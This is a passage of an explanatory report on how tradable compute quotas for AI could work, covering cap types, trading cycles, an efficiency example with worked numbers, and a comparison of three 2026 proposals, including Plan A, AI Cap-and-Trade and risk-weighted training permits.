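# Trading Compute Quotas Between States and Companies

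## What a tradable compute quota is and how permit trading works

A tradable compute quota is a limited right to use or own computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence, which the holder may sell or lease. The idea comes from environmental policy, where governments set a ceiling on a pollutant, hand out or sell emission rights that add up to the ceiling, and let the holders trade them. Economists call this cap-and-trade. For AI, an authority would set a total amount of compute for a group of states or companies, give each of them a quota made up of individual allowances, and record who holds which allowances in an official registry.

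As of early December 2026, no law or treaty caps the total compute used for AI, so there are no allowances to trade. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI before the US Congress on 4 December, none of them passed. One, a discussion draft named the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal testing body require companies to keep within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include compute. An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, looks further off. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might not be achievable. The closest existing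 thing to a national compute quota is the set of US export rules that restrict which AI chips some countries can buy.

Some laws set compute thresholds, which place duties on developers who cross them but do not limit how much compute they may use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has such a threshold, as did President Biden's executive order on AI until President Trump revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how crossing a threshold triggers duties to report, evaluate the model and monitor incidents.

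### Why compute

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and use without leaving less for anyone else, whereas compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for regulating compute on four properties, including detectability, excludability and quantifiability. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because an owner or a government can keep a user away from a chip far more easily than from a file. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

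The fourth property is that very few firms make the hardware. ASML alone builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan made about 90% of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in the early 2020s, according to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues. An authority counting these chips would therefore have few factories to monitor.

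Quantifiability is the property of compute that matters most for a trading scheme, because each allowance must cover a specific amount. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found no standardised method for measuring the compute that went into a model, but judged the details not critical because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold that triggers a report, but less reasonable for an allowance with a price, since a 10% difference in the count would change the bill by 10%.

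Compute is also a proxy for what AI systems can do, which is what regulators care about. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. A fixed FLOP cap would therefore allow more capable systems each year.

### What a cap can limit

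A cap on compute can limit a single training run, the stock of chips, or total use over a period, and the type of cap determines whether there is anything to trade.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that limits the size of individual training runs. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would have no oversight. The treaty would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when it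 begins. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit.

Under this rule nobody has anything to sell, because the limit applies to each training run, not to a holder's total compute. A developer who trains nothing all year has no unused allowance, and two developers who each stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP have not drawn on a common pool. Nor can anyone combine two permissions to train at 10^24 FLOP into one permission to train at 2 × 10^24. Similarly, a driver who stays below the speed limit cannot sell the difference to another driver. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped each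 underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not give either side a total number of kilotons to divide among its tests.

A cap on the stock of chips creates a budget. The natural unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures an AI chip by the number of H100s that would match its performance. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. A state with a quota of one million H100-equivalents could own chips up to that total. Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to this. In the passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their total production of compute and robots and sell tradable permits to build them.

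A stock quota need not be tradable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another precedent Scher and colleagues use, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. Article XVIII banned the parties from selling or giving warships to any foreign navy. The drafters wanted to preserve the ratio between the fleets, which a market in ships would have undone. States that agreed on compute quotas to preserve a balance of power might well want a similar ban.

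The third kind of cap limits total compute use over a period, such as FLOP per year, and is the closest to a carbon market. Two proposals from 2026 take this form. *AI Cap-and-Trade* would put an annual cap on inference, which means running finished models for consumers, while Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* would cap the compute for high-stakes training runs. The choice between training and inference matters a great deal because, although a single chatbot answer takes very little compute, all the answers a widely used model gives over its life can take several orders of magnitude more than its training did.

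A stock cap also loosely limits use. One H100 running at full capacity for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 operations, so a million of them could perform about 3 × 10^28. Real use would be lower, because chips are sometimes idle or waiting for data. A cap on use, by contrast, lets a company own idle chips, and a rival might worry about how quickly the company could switch them on.

Other recent proposals would limit how each company divides its compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to use no more than, say, 15% of their GPU-hours for research that makes models more capable; the company in their example uses 64%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested minimum shares instead, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open. These proposals limit use over time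 but do not fix a total, so a company that doubles its chips doubles the research it may do. *AI Cap-and-Trade* similarly distinguishes a pollution cap from a "credit program", in which each firm has a baseline and total emissions can keep rising. If companies could trade unused parts of a 15% share, they would be trading credits of that kind.

A cap on total compute use also doesn't separately limit the size of individual training runs, and trade allows larger ones. Suppose ten companies each receive allowances for 10^26 FLOP a year. Without trade, the largest possible training run that year is 10^26 FLOP. If one company buys the other nine companies' allowances, it can train at 10^27 FLOP without exceeding the cap. A regulator worried about very large runs would need to limit run size as well as total use.

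### What changes hands

Parties can transfer three different things in this area, and in news reports "compute trading" often means something other than allowances.

An allowance is an entry in a registry. When a company sells one, its right to use compute shrinks and the buyer's grows, but no chips move. Selling a chip transfers the capacity to compute, but under a cap on use the buyer could not lawfully run it without allowances to cover that use. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no allowances, but it lets chips move only after fourteen days' notice and with the approval of the treaty's technical body. A computing hour is a service. The customer sends work to a data centre, and the owner's chips perform it there.

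For rented hours, the scheme needs a rule about who owes the allowance. If the data-centre owner owes it, the rent will include its cost and customers need not know the scheme exists. If the customer owes it, every customer needs an account in the registry, and the authority has to know who is running each job. A company could also lease any of the three. When an allowance is leased, the right returns to its owner at the end of the term unless the lessee has used it up.

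The market in compute hours is large, and financial exchanges want to build on it. CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, planned to open futures on the hourly rental price of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The launch slipped. In September, The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval from the US derivatives regulator in time. By 29 October the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its request for input on such contracts, and exchanges were preparing to launch them, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. These futures let traders fix or bet on a price. They give buyers no right to compute under a cap, because no cap exists, but a published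 rental price would help anyone estimate what an allowance was worth.

### One trading cycle

Suppose an authority caps the combined compute use of two companies, A and B, at 100 units for the year. A unit might be 10^24 FLOP.

The first step is to set a cap below what participants would otherwise use. If A and B would have used only 90 units between them without a cap, allowances are worth almost nothing and the scheme changes nothing. The European Union's carbon market had this problem when it opened in 2005. Christoph recalls that the authorities issued too many permits and that prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap. The emissions the market covers have since fallen by about 47%, though the cap is not the only cause.

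Next the authority distributes the 100 allowances. It can give them away by a formula or sell them at auction. The simplest formula is past use, but this favours whoever used the most compute before the scheme began and gives everyone a reason to inflate their use while the authority measures the baseline. Other formulas could use population or economic output. At an auction the companies pay for their allowances, which raises revenue for the authority. In the example, the authority gives A and B 50 allowances each.

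The companies trade allowances during the year, directly or through an exchange, and a sale is complete when the registry moves the allowance from the seller's account to the buyer's. Each company measures its compute use, and an auditor checks the figures. Christoph points out that cloud providers already meter and bill compute by the GPU-hour. Checking is much harder between rival states.

After the year ends, each company surrenders allowances equal to its measured use, and the authority cancels them so that nobody can use them again. If A bought 20 allowances from B and used 70 units, it surrenders 70. A company that surrenders too few pays a penalty. In the European carbon market this is €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and the company must still surrender the missing allowances later. Without that requirement, companies could exceed the cap by paying the penalty.

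If B holds 30 allowances and uses only 25 units, it has 5 left. Whether it can keep them depends on the banking rules. Where banking is allowed, an allowance keeps some value even in a year when allowances are plentiful, because the holder can save it for a year when they are scarce. In the first phase of the European market, from 2005 to 2007, firms generally could not carry allowances into the second phase, and by the end of 2007 the surplus ones had become almost worthless. The drawback of banking for compute is that a holder could save allowances for several years and use them all at once, because the cap holds only on average over the years.

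### The efficiency argument

The economist J. H. Dales made the case for markets in pollution rights in *Pollution, Property and Prices*, his 1968 book about waste in Canadian waters. A regulator who wants to cut pollution by half seldom knows which factories can cut cheaply, and ordering each of them to cut by half is simple but wasteful. Dales proposed fixing the total, issuing transferable rights up to that total, and letting the factories decide how much to cut. Those that could cut cheaply would do so and sell their unused rights to the others. In 1972 W. David Montgomery proved in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* that, under stated conditions, such a market has an equilibrium that meets the target at the lowest total cost.

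For compute, the case for trading depends on how much each holder values using it. Suppose there are two holders, A and B. When A already uses q units, one more is worth 120 − q to it after paying for chips and electricity. When B already uses q units, one more is worth 80 − q to it after the same expenses. Without a cap, A would use 120 units and B would use 80, so a cap of 100 halves their total use. If each holder gets 50 allowances, A's next unit is worth 70 to it and B's last unit is worth 30. Both are better off if B sells A one allowance at any price between 30 and 70.

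They keep trading until the last unit is worth the same to both. A party's last unit is worth 120 − q to A and 80 − q to B, where q is the number of units that party holds. Since they hold 100 units in total, trading stops when A has 70 and B has 30. The last unit is then worth 50 to each, which is the market price. The 20 units A buys are worth between 70 and 50 each to A, or 1,200 in all at an average of 60. They are worth between 30 and 50 each to B, or 800 in all at an average of 40. A pays B 20 × 50 = 1,000 for them.

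| | Units before | Units after | Change in use value | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | +1,200 | −1,000 | +200 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −800 | +1,000 | +200 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | +400 | 0 | +400 |

Total use is still 100 units, but those units now produce 400 more in value. The two sides split the gain evenly because their value curves have the same slope; with other curves, one side would gain more.

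The initial distribution of allowances decides who gets the money but doesn't affect who does the computing. If A receives all 100 allowances, it sells 30 to B for 1,500. If B receives them all, it sells 70 to A for 3,500. If the authority auctions them at 50, it collects 5,000. In every case A ends with 70 units and B with 30. This result is useful to quota negotiators because it suggests that states could argue about fairness without reducing efficiency. Montgomery's own version was more limited, holding for any initial distribution when licences were written in terms of pollution at particular places, but not in general when they simply counted emissions.

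The result holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that trading is cheap. Suppose each unit traded costs 10 in fees and paperwork. If A and B start with 50 each, they stop trading at 65 and 35, when the gap between what a unit is worth to A and to B has shrunk to 10. If A starts with all 100, they stop at 75 and 25, so final use now depends on the initial distribution.

The full gain from trade also requires that no holder be large enough to move the price. If A is the only buyer and can set a take-it-or-leave-it price per unit, it does best to buy about 13 units at about 43 each. A's net gain then rises from 200 to about 267, B's falls to about 89, and about 44 of the possible total gain of 400 is lost. This is a serious concern for compute because there are at most a few dozen organisations at the frontier of AI.

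Holders must also comply. If the penalty for a missing allowance is 40 and there is no duty to make up the shortfall, both companies will use compute until the last unit is worth 40. A then uses 80 and B uses 40, which is 20 over the cap. Holders must also want the money from selling spare allowances, so the model does not apply to a state that keeps them so that a rival cannot have them.

The last condition is that a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. This is very nearly true of carbon dioxide, because a tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but it is doubtful for compute. The 20 units that move from B to A may let A train a system that neither company could have trained with 50 units, yet the sum above counts the transfer only as 1,200 of extra value.

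## Three proposals of 2026 for trading compute allowances

Three proposals for tradable compute allowances appeared in 2026, and they have little in common beyond the mechanism. One is part of a scenario for a treaty between the United States and China. Another would reward AI companies for saving electricity. The third would make companies pay more to train models that evaluators consider risky.

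### Plan A: national caps on robots and chips

Plan A is the main scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. Its six authors recommend the plan as policy but don't expect it to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. AI companies publish their research, and each power can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts.

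AI at that level could do most jobs, including designing robots and running chip factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, said in a July interview (80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that the result would be an artificial workforce that doubles once or twice a year. He said cap-and-trade on compute and robots is "not one of the core principles" of the plan. The countries adopt it because they fear such fast growth will be destabilising. They limit the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year, which Kokotajlo says holds the economy to about one doubling a year. The US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

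These limits are very loose by present standards. Five billion H100-equivalents at full capacity would perform about 1.5 × 10^32 operations a year, enough for 150,000 training runs of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs today. The cap is therefore too loose to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, which Plan A relies on the pause and published research to prevent. It would, however, limit the extra compute available for a race if the deal broke down, which Kokotajlo treats as one of the main dangers of a long slowdown.

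Fourfold growth also changes what a quota is worth. If production quadruples every year, three quarters of the chips at the end of a year are less than a year old. A country with half of the world's compute that kept all its old chips but received no new permits would have only an eighth a year later. Existing stocks would soon stop mattering, so negotiators would be arguing about shares of future production.

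Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, about half of US economic output in 2025, or some $47,000 for every American. Plan A's citizens' dividend for 2032 is $45,000. The comparison is rough because the government might charge only for new robots and would also sell compute permits, but it indicates how much the dividend depends on permit sales. By the late 2030s, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs, so most voters would depend far more on permit revenue than on wages.

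### Who could trade with whom under Plan A

The caps apply to countries, while companies hold the permits. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a summary of the scenario, describes governments auctioning permits and paying the proceeds to citizens, and Kokotajlo also describes the revenue going through the government. A factory owner in Ohio would presumably buy a permit from the US government or another American company. Neither account describes permits being traded across borders. If a Chinese company could use an American permit, China would exceed its cap unless the two governments also adjusted their caps.

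Governments might have an economic reason to allow permit trading between countries. The United States has the advantage in compute in the scenario, while China leads in making industrial and humanoid robots today. By the usual efficiency argument, China would sell compute permits and buy robot permits, and both economies would gain. But China would also fall further behind in compute, and Plan A gives fear of falling behind as China's main reason to sign. Restricting permit trading to within each country avoids this problem but forgoes those gains.

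National caps also need a rule for chips kept abroad. Plan A would put some new American data centres in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If each country's cap covered the chips inside its borders, the American chips would count against Mongolia's quota, so chips have to count against their owner's quota wherever they are.

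Plan A might cap consumer chips as well as robots and AI chips. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a secret AI project could buy up consumer chips if the world made enough of them, so the plan has a fallback. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap and trade these chips, redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or cap only the chips that manufacturers had not redesigned. Under the last option, if an allowance costs $200, a manufacturer gains from any redesign that costs less than $200 a chip.

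The plan also sets limits by type of use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, lists worldwide ceilings on inference that depend on whether the provider guarantees that it keeps no record of what customers ask: 100,000 H100-equivalents with a full guarantee, 100 million with a partial one, and 100 billion with none. Permits for these categories could not be interchangeable, because holders could then exceed the smaller ceilings by swapping ordinary permits one for one for the far scarcer private ones.

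### Objections to Plan A's caps

Dividing the caps would be hard because every obvious formula favours one side. Shares based on existing stocks would give the United States most of the compute and China most of the robots. Shares based on population would give China about four times as much of both as the United States, while shares based on economic output at market prices would favour the United States. The parties would also need to define a robot. Chips can be compared in H100-equivalents, but robots have no such common measure, and a permit that costs $200,000 per robot regardless of size encourages manufacturers to build fewer, larger ones.

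*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the broader problem that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between states. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want it banned. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critic doubts that either government would expose its economy to destruction by the other without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better mechanism, but that even improvised bargaining, with research in the open, would be better than the present situation.

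That reply is weaker for a cap than for a ban on one research method. Governments can argue about bans as they come up, but a cap needs a number for every year, and permit holders need to know it in advance. A company deciding whether to pay $200,000 for a robot permit has to guess how many more permits governments will release after the next round of bargaining. Carbon markets write the cap into law years ahead. Plan A's fourfold rule could give permit holders the same notice if both governments treated it as binding and not as a starting point for negotiation.

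Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, criticised the plan's economics. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a rebuttal by the plan's authors, quotes the objections at length. Krier calls the permit income "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning money that exists only because the state keeps permits scarce, and likens the arrangement to central planning. Krier also doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, or that permit revenue could pay every American $1 million a year by 2035. Krier thinks the model moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and able to replace almost all labour. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that other critics have similar doubts about how quickly AI would spread.

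One author answered the objection about central planning by saying that cap-and-trade seemed to them "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation". The objection and the answer concern different decisions. Under cap-and-trade the market decides which companies get the robots, but the state still decides how many robots there are, and in this proposal it would also depend on the revenue from permits. Since issuing more permits lowers the price of each, the government would have a motive to issue few or many, whichever brings in more.

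On growth, the authors answer that if AI can fully automate the production of robots and chips, rapid exponential growth follows from ordinary economic models. They suspect that Krier does not expect AI to get that far. A reader objected that someone can expect superintelligence and still expect its effects to spread slowly. The author replied that such disagreements usually turn out to be about what AI will be able to do.

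The cap itself does not depend much on who is right. If Krier is right and robot production only doubles each year, a limit of fourfold growth never binds, permits cost almost nothing, and the scheme is a harmless formality. But the dividend disappears along with the permit price. Slower automation would leave more people in work, and fewer would need the dividend. A government that had already promised $45,000 a head would still have to find the money elsewhere.

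Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Two of them, Larsen and Dean, have since suggested a stopgap, a 15% limit on compute for capabilities research starting in January 2027. They estimate that it would delay an AI-driven surge in AI progress by about a year, giving governments time to set up something more durable.

### Free allowances for inference

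Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi published *AI Cap-and-Trade* in January 2026. They want AI to use less electricity and small companies and universities to have a better chance against the large laboratories. They estimate that answering about 2.5 billion prompts a day takes OpenAI around 10^27 FLOP a year and emits about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

Their cap covers only inference for customers, because they think capping model development would be harsh and would damage research. This leaves out much of what AI companies do. In Larsen and Dean's example, serving customers takes only 19% of the company's compute. The cap would also exclude inference for the company's own use, such as running coding agents for its engineers.

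Companies above a certain size would receive allowances free of charge. Bornstein and Bedi fear that if companies had to buy them, some would move abroad, and they call this AI leakage. They take the formula from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

In a carbon market, a steelmaker's output is its tonnes of steel, and the benchmark is an efficient plant's emissions per tonne. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi measure output in FLOP and set the benchmark in watts per FLOP, so an allowance is a right to use electricity. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the authority could raise it for a company that uses hydropower and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or abused a monopoly.

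Suppose the benchmark is 1 unit of electricity per FLOP and two companies each run 1,000 FLOP, so each receives 1,000 allowances. The efficient company needs only 0.8 units per FLOP, so it uses 800 allowances and can sell 200. The inefficient one needs 1.25 units per FLOP, so it has to buy 250 more or run fewer FLOP.

Because the formula measures output in FLOP, it rewards better chips and cooling, which cut the watts per FLOP, but penalizes better algorithms, which cut the FLOP needed. A steelmaker that finds a way to use less coal still makes the same steel and keeps its allowances, whereas an AI company that finds a way to answer questions with half the FLOP is counted as halving its output and loses half its allowances. Yet the paper's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, whose models needed less computation because their designers changed the architecture. Counting output in answers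 or words generated would fix this problem, although a long answer is not always worth more than a short one.

The benchmark would also need agreed figures for each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* rates an H100 at 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues use 990 trillion, which also counts the specialised matrix units that do most AI arithmetic. An authority that used the lower figure would calculate more than seven times as much energy per FLOP for the same chip as one that used the higher figure.

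### The model and a test of it

Bornstein and Bedi back their scheme with a small model. A company chooses how many FLOP, x, to use for inference in a year. More FLOP make its AI perform better, with diminishing returns, and the model represents the remaining shortfall in performance as x^(−k), where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a. The company wants to make its utility as large as possible:

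u = −x^(−k) − ax

One more FLOP reduces the shortfall by k·x^(−(k+1)) and costs a. The company stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now add allowances. The company receives enough for F FLOP and can buy or sell at a price of b per FLOP. Since an unused allowance is worth b, it sells whatever it does not use, F − x, or buys if the difference is negative. Its utility becomes

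u = −x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x)

Each FLOP now costs a to run and another b in allowances that the company could have sold. Setting the benefit of one more FLOP equal to a + b gives

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The paper's theorem is that the company uses fewer FLOP than before, because a + b is larger than a. For example, with k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07.

The company may even be better off. Its utility is −0.2 without the scheme and −0.283 + 0.01F with it, so it gains if it receives allowances for more than about 8.3 FLOP. But companies cannot all gain in this way. If they were identical and received 10 each, all would want to sell and nobody would buy. The price b is fixed in the model, but in a real market it would fall until purchases matched sales. A price of 0.01 would hold among identical companies only if each received allowances for 7.07 FLOP, which would leave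 each at −0.212, slightly worse off than without the scheme. This weakens the suggestion that the industry would profit from a cap, though it is no argument against a cap meant to prevent harm outside the companies.

A more serious problem is that the theorem treats F as fixed. Under the allocation formula F depends on output, and output is the company's own FLOP use. Suppose that allocation follows current use and that the company earns r allowances for every allowance it needs. Then F = rx, and the utility is

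u = −x^(−k) − (a + b − rb)x

The efficient company in the earlier example needs 0.8 allowances per FLOP and receives 1, so r = 1.25. Running one more FLOP costs it 0.01 for electricity and hardware and 0.01 for allowances, but earns it new allowances worth 0.0125. The net cost is 0.0075, which is lower than with no scheme, and use rises to 11.5.

| How the company gets allowances | Net cost of one more FLOP | FLOP used |
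|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0.0100 | 10.0 |
| A fixed amount | 0.0200 | 7.07 |
| 1 for each one needed | 0.0100 | 10.0 |
| 1.25 for each one needed | 0.0075 | 11.5 |

The scheme would still save some electricity. If the efficient and the inefficient company trade in one market, with k = 1 and a = 0.01 for both, the allowance price settles at 0.01. The efficient company goes from 10 FLOP to about 11.2 and the inefficient one from 10 to about 8.9. Together they run slightly more FLOP than before on about 2% less electricity, because work moves to the better hardware.

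A delay in updating the allocation weakens the incentive to expand. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European use of a two-year rolling average, under which a FLOP run today earns allowances over the next two years. If the efficient company values next year's money 10% less than this year's, its use is about 10.5, still above the level without a scheme. If it values next year's money 30% less, perhaps because it doubts that the scheme will last, its use is about 9.3.

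The delay has its own drawback in an industry growing this fast. A start-up that doubles its inference every year ran half its present volume last year and a quarter the year before, so a two-year average would give it allowances for only 37.5% of its current output. It would have to buy most of the rest, quite possibly from the large companies that Bornstein and Bedi want it to compete with.

The formula also doesn't fix the total number of allowances. If every company runs twice as many FLOP, the authority issues twice as many allowances, which makes the scheme closer to what the paper calls a credit program. The authority could solve this by setting a total first and scaling every company's allocation down to fit. Companies would still have a reason to expand to get a larger share, but their expansion would raise the price of allowances while total electricity use stayed at the cap.

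### Risk-weighted permits for training

Joel Christoph's February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum is the only one of the three proposals that would limit compute because of what a particular model might do. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes and fall under the cap. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a run requires. Christoph compares this with rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans.

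Suppose one permit costs $1 million and covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100 permits at that multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80, costing $80 million, while a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150, costing $150 million. The careless developer would save money by reaching the higher standard if doing so cost less than $70 million.

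The multiplier also affects who wins the auction. Suppose the careless developer values 10^24 FLOP at $1.2 million and the careful one values it at $800,000. Without multipliers, the careless developer would outbid the careful one. With them, a permit allows the careless developer two thirds of 10^24 FLOP, worth $800,000 to it, and allows the careful one 1.25 times 10^24 FLOP, worth $1 million to it. The careful developer therefore wins the permit, so trade can move compute towards safer companies even when riskier ones value it more.

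However, risk weighting means that the number of permits no longer fixes the amount of compute. A thousand permits allow 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP if every developer has a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 6.7 × 10^26 if every developer is at 1.5. If evaluators became more lenient, total training would rise even if the regulator issued no extra permits. The regulator could adjust the number of permits as the average multiplier changed, but then nobody would know that number in advance.

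Multipliers of this size would not save developers enough to cover expensive safety measures. Lifland and colleagues hope that a limit on the risk each company may impose would lead companies to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Under Christoph's scheme, a careless developer who switched to such an algorithm would need 10^27 FLOP for the run in the example, or 1,000 permits at a multiplier of 1. Its multiplier would have to fall to 0.15 to keep its permit bill at $150 million, and it would still have to pay for ten times as much computing. A regulator that wanted to encourage such choices would need a very wide range of multipliers, and therefore great confidence in the evaluations used to set them.

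Christoph leaves open who would turn an evaluation into a multiplier. At $1 million a permit, lowering the multiplier for a single run of 10^26 FLOP from 1.0 to 0.9 saves $10 million, so developers would have a strong interest in choosing or pressuring the evaluator. If developers paid for their own evaluations, evaluators would have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling. A government body could do the evaluations instead, but Lifland and colleagues warn that risk assessment is subjective enough to leave room for official malice or incompetence. Multipliers would be even more sensitive in an international scheme, since an American evaluator could make every Chinese training run more expensive.

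Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs permits before it starts a run, when there is no model to evaluate. The regulator could set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's safeguards and previous models, then correct it after testing the finished model. A developer whose model turned out to be dangerous would owe more permits, but only after it had trained the model.

For enforcement, Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties, so that compliance costs less than evasion. If a run needs 150 permits at $1 million each and the regulator audits one run in ten, a developer who cares only about money will cheat unless the penalty is above $1.5 billion. Large AI companies could pay that, and one that expected the run to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might accept the risk. Raising the penalty with each offence would do little to deter such a company,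 because it would need to cheat only once.

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold. The regulator would have to add related runs together, which requires deciding which runs are related. Larsen and Dean face a similar difficulty in separating capabilities research from other work, and they concede that the distinction is hard to define precisely.

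### How the proposals compare

| | Plan A | *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Christoph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the cap | Production of robots and chips | Electricity for customer inference | Compute for high-stakes training |
| Holders of allowances | Companies, under national caps | Companies above a size threshold | Developers of high-stakes models |
| Way of issuing them | Sale by governments | Free, by formula | Auction |
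| Purpose | Slower economic growth, income for citizens | Efficiency, help for small companies | Safer training, wider access to auditing |

A company could need all three kinds of allowance at once, because buying a chip, training a model on it and serving customers are separate activities. An allowance from one scheme would be no use in another. A trade that helps with one purpose can also work against another. If a small company sells its spare inference allowances to a large laboratory, it gains income, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, but the laboratory can serve more customers and earn more money for training.

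Only Plan A gives quotas to states. Christoph would instead share the benefits with poorer countries by spending auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in places that lack them, and by having coalitions of countries recognise one another's audits. A government in Southeast Asia or Africa would receive money and expertise, but no allowances to use, lease or withhold. A national quota would give it something to bargain with, even if it had few chips.

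## How compute differs from pollution as something to cap and trade

The efficiency argument for trading assumes that a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. This is nearly true of carbon dioxide, which spreads through the whole atmosphere, so the authority only has to watch the total. Economists call such a pollutant uniform. Carbon markets ignore the small differences that remain. Legal Planet's *CO2 may be more than a global problem* quotes a modelling study in which local carbon dioxide emissions worsen smog and may cause 300 to 1,000 early deaths a year in the United States.

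Nitrogen oxides (NOx), which come from burning fuel and help to form smog, do different amounts of damage depending on who lives downwind. *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market* (Deschenes and Weber, 2025) studies a NOx market that covered 1,769 generating units in the eastern United States from 2003 to 2008. It estimates that equal percentage cuts at every coal unit would have cost about six times as much as the market did, for about the same benefit to air quality. Trade did no extra harm because a plant's cost of cutting pollution was almost unrelated to the damage its pollution caused. A compute market could not count on cost and harm being unrelated.

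### Concentration

Trade lets one company train a larger model under the same cap, which matters most if models become dangerous at a certain size. Suppose ten companies each hold allowances for 10 units of compute, and a dangerous system takes 40 units to build. No company has enough to build it, but one that buys allowances for 40 more units from the others will have 50, while the total stays at 100. In a carbon market, the same purchases would only change where the emissions occur.

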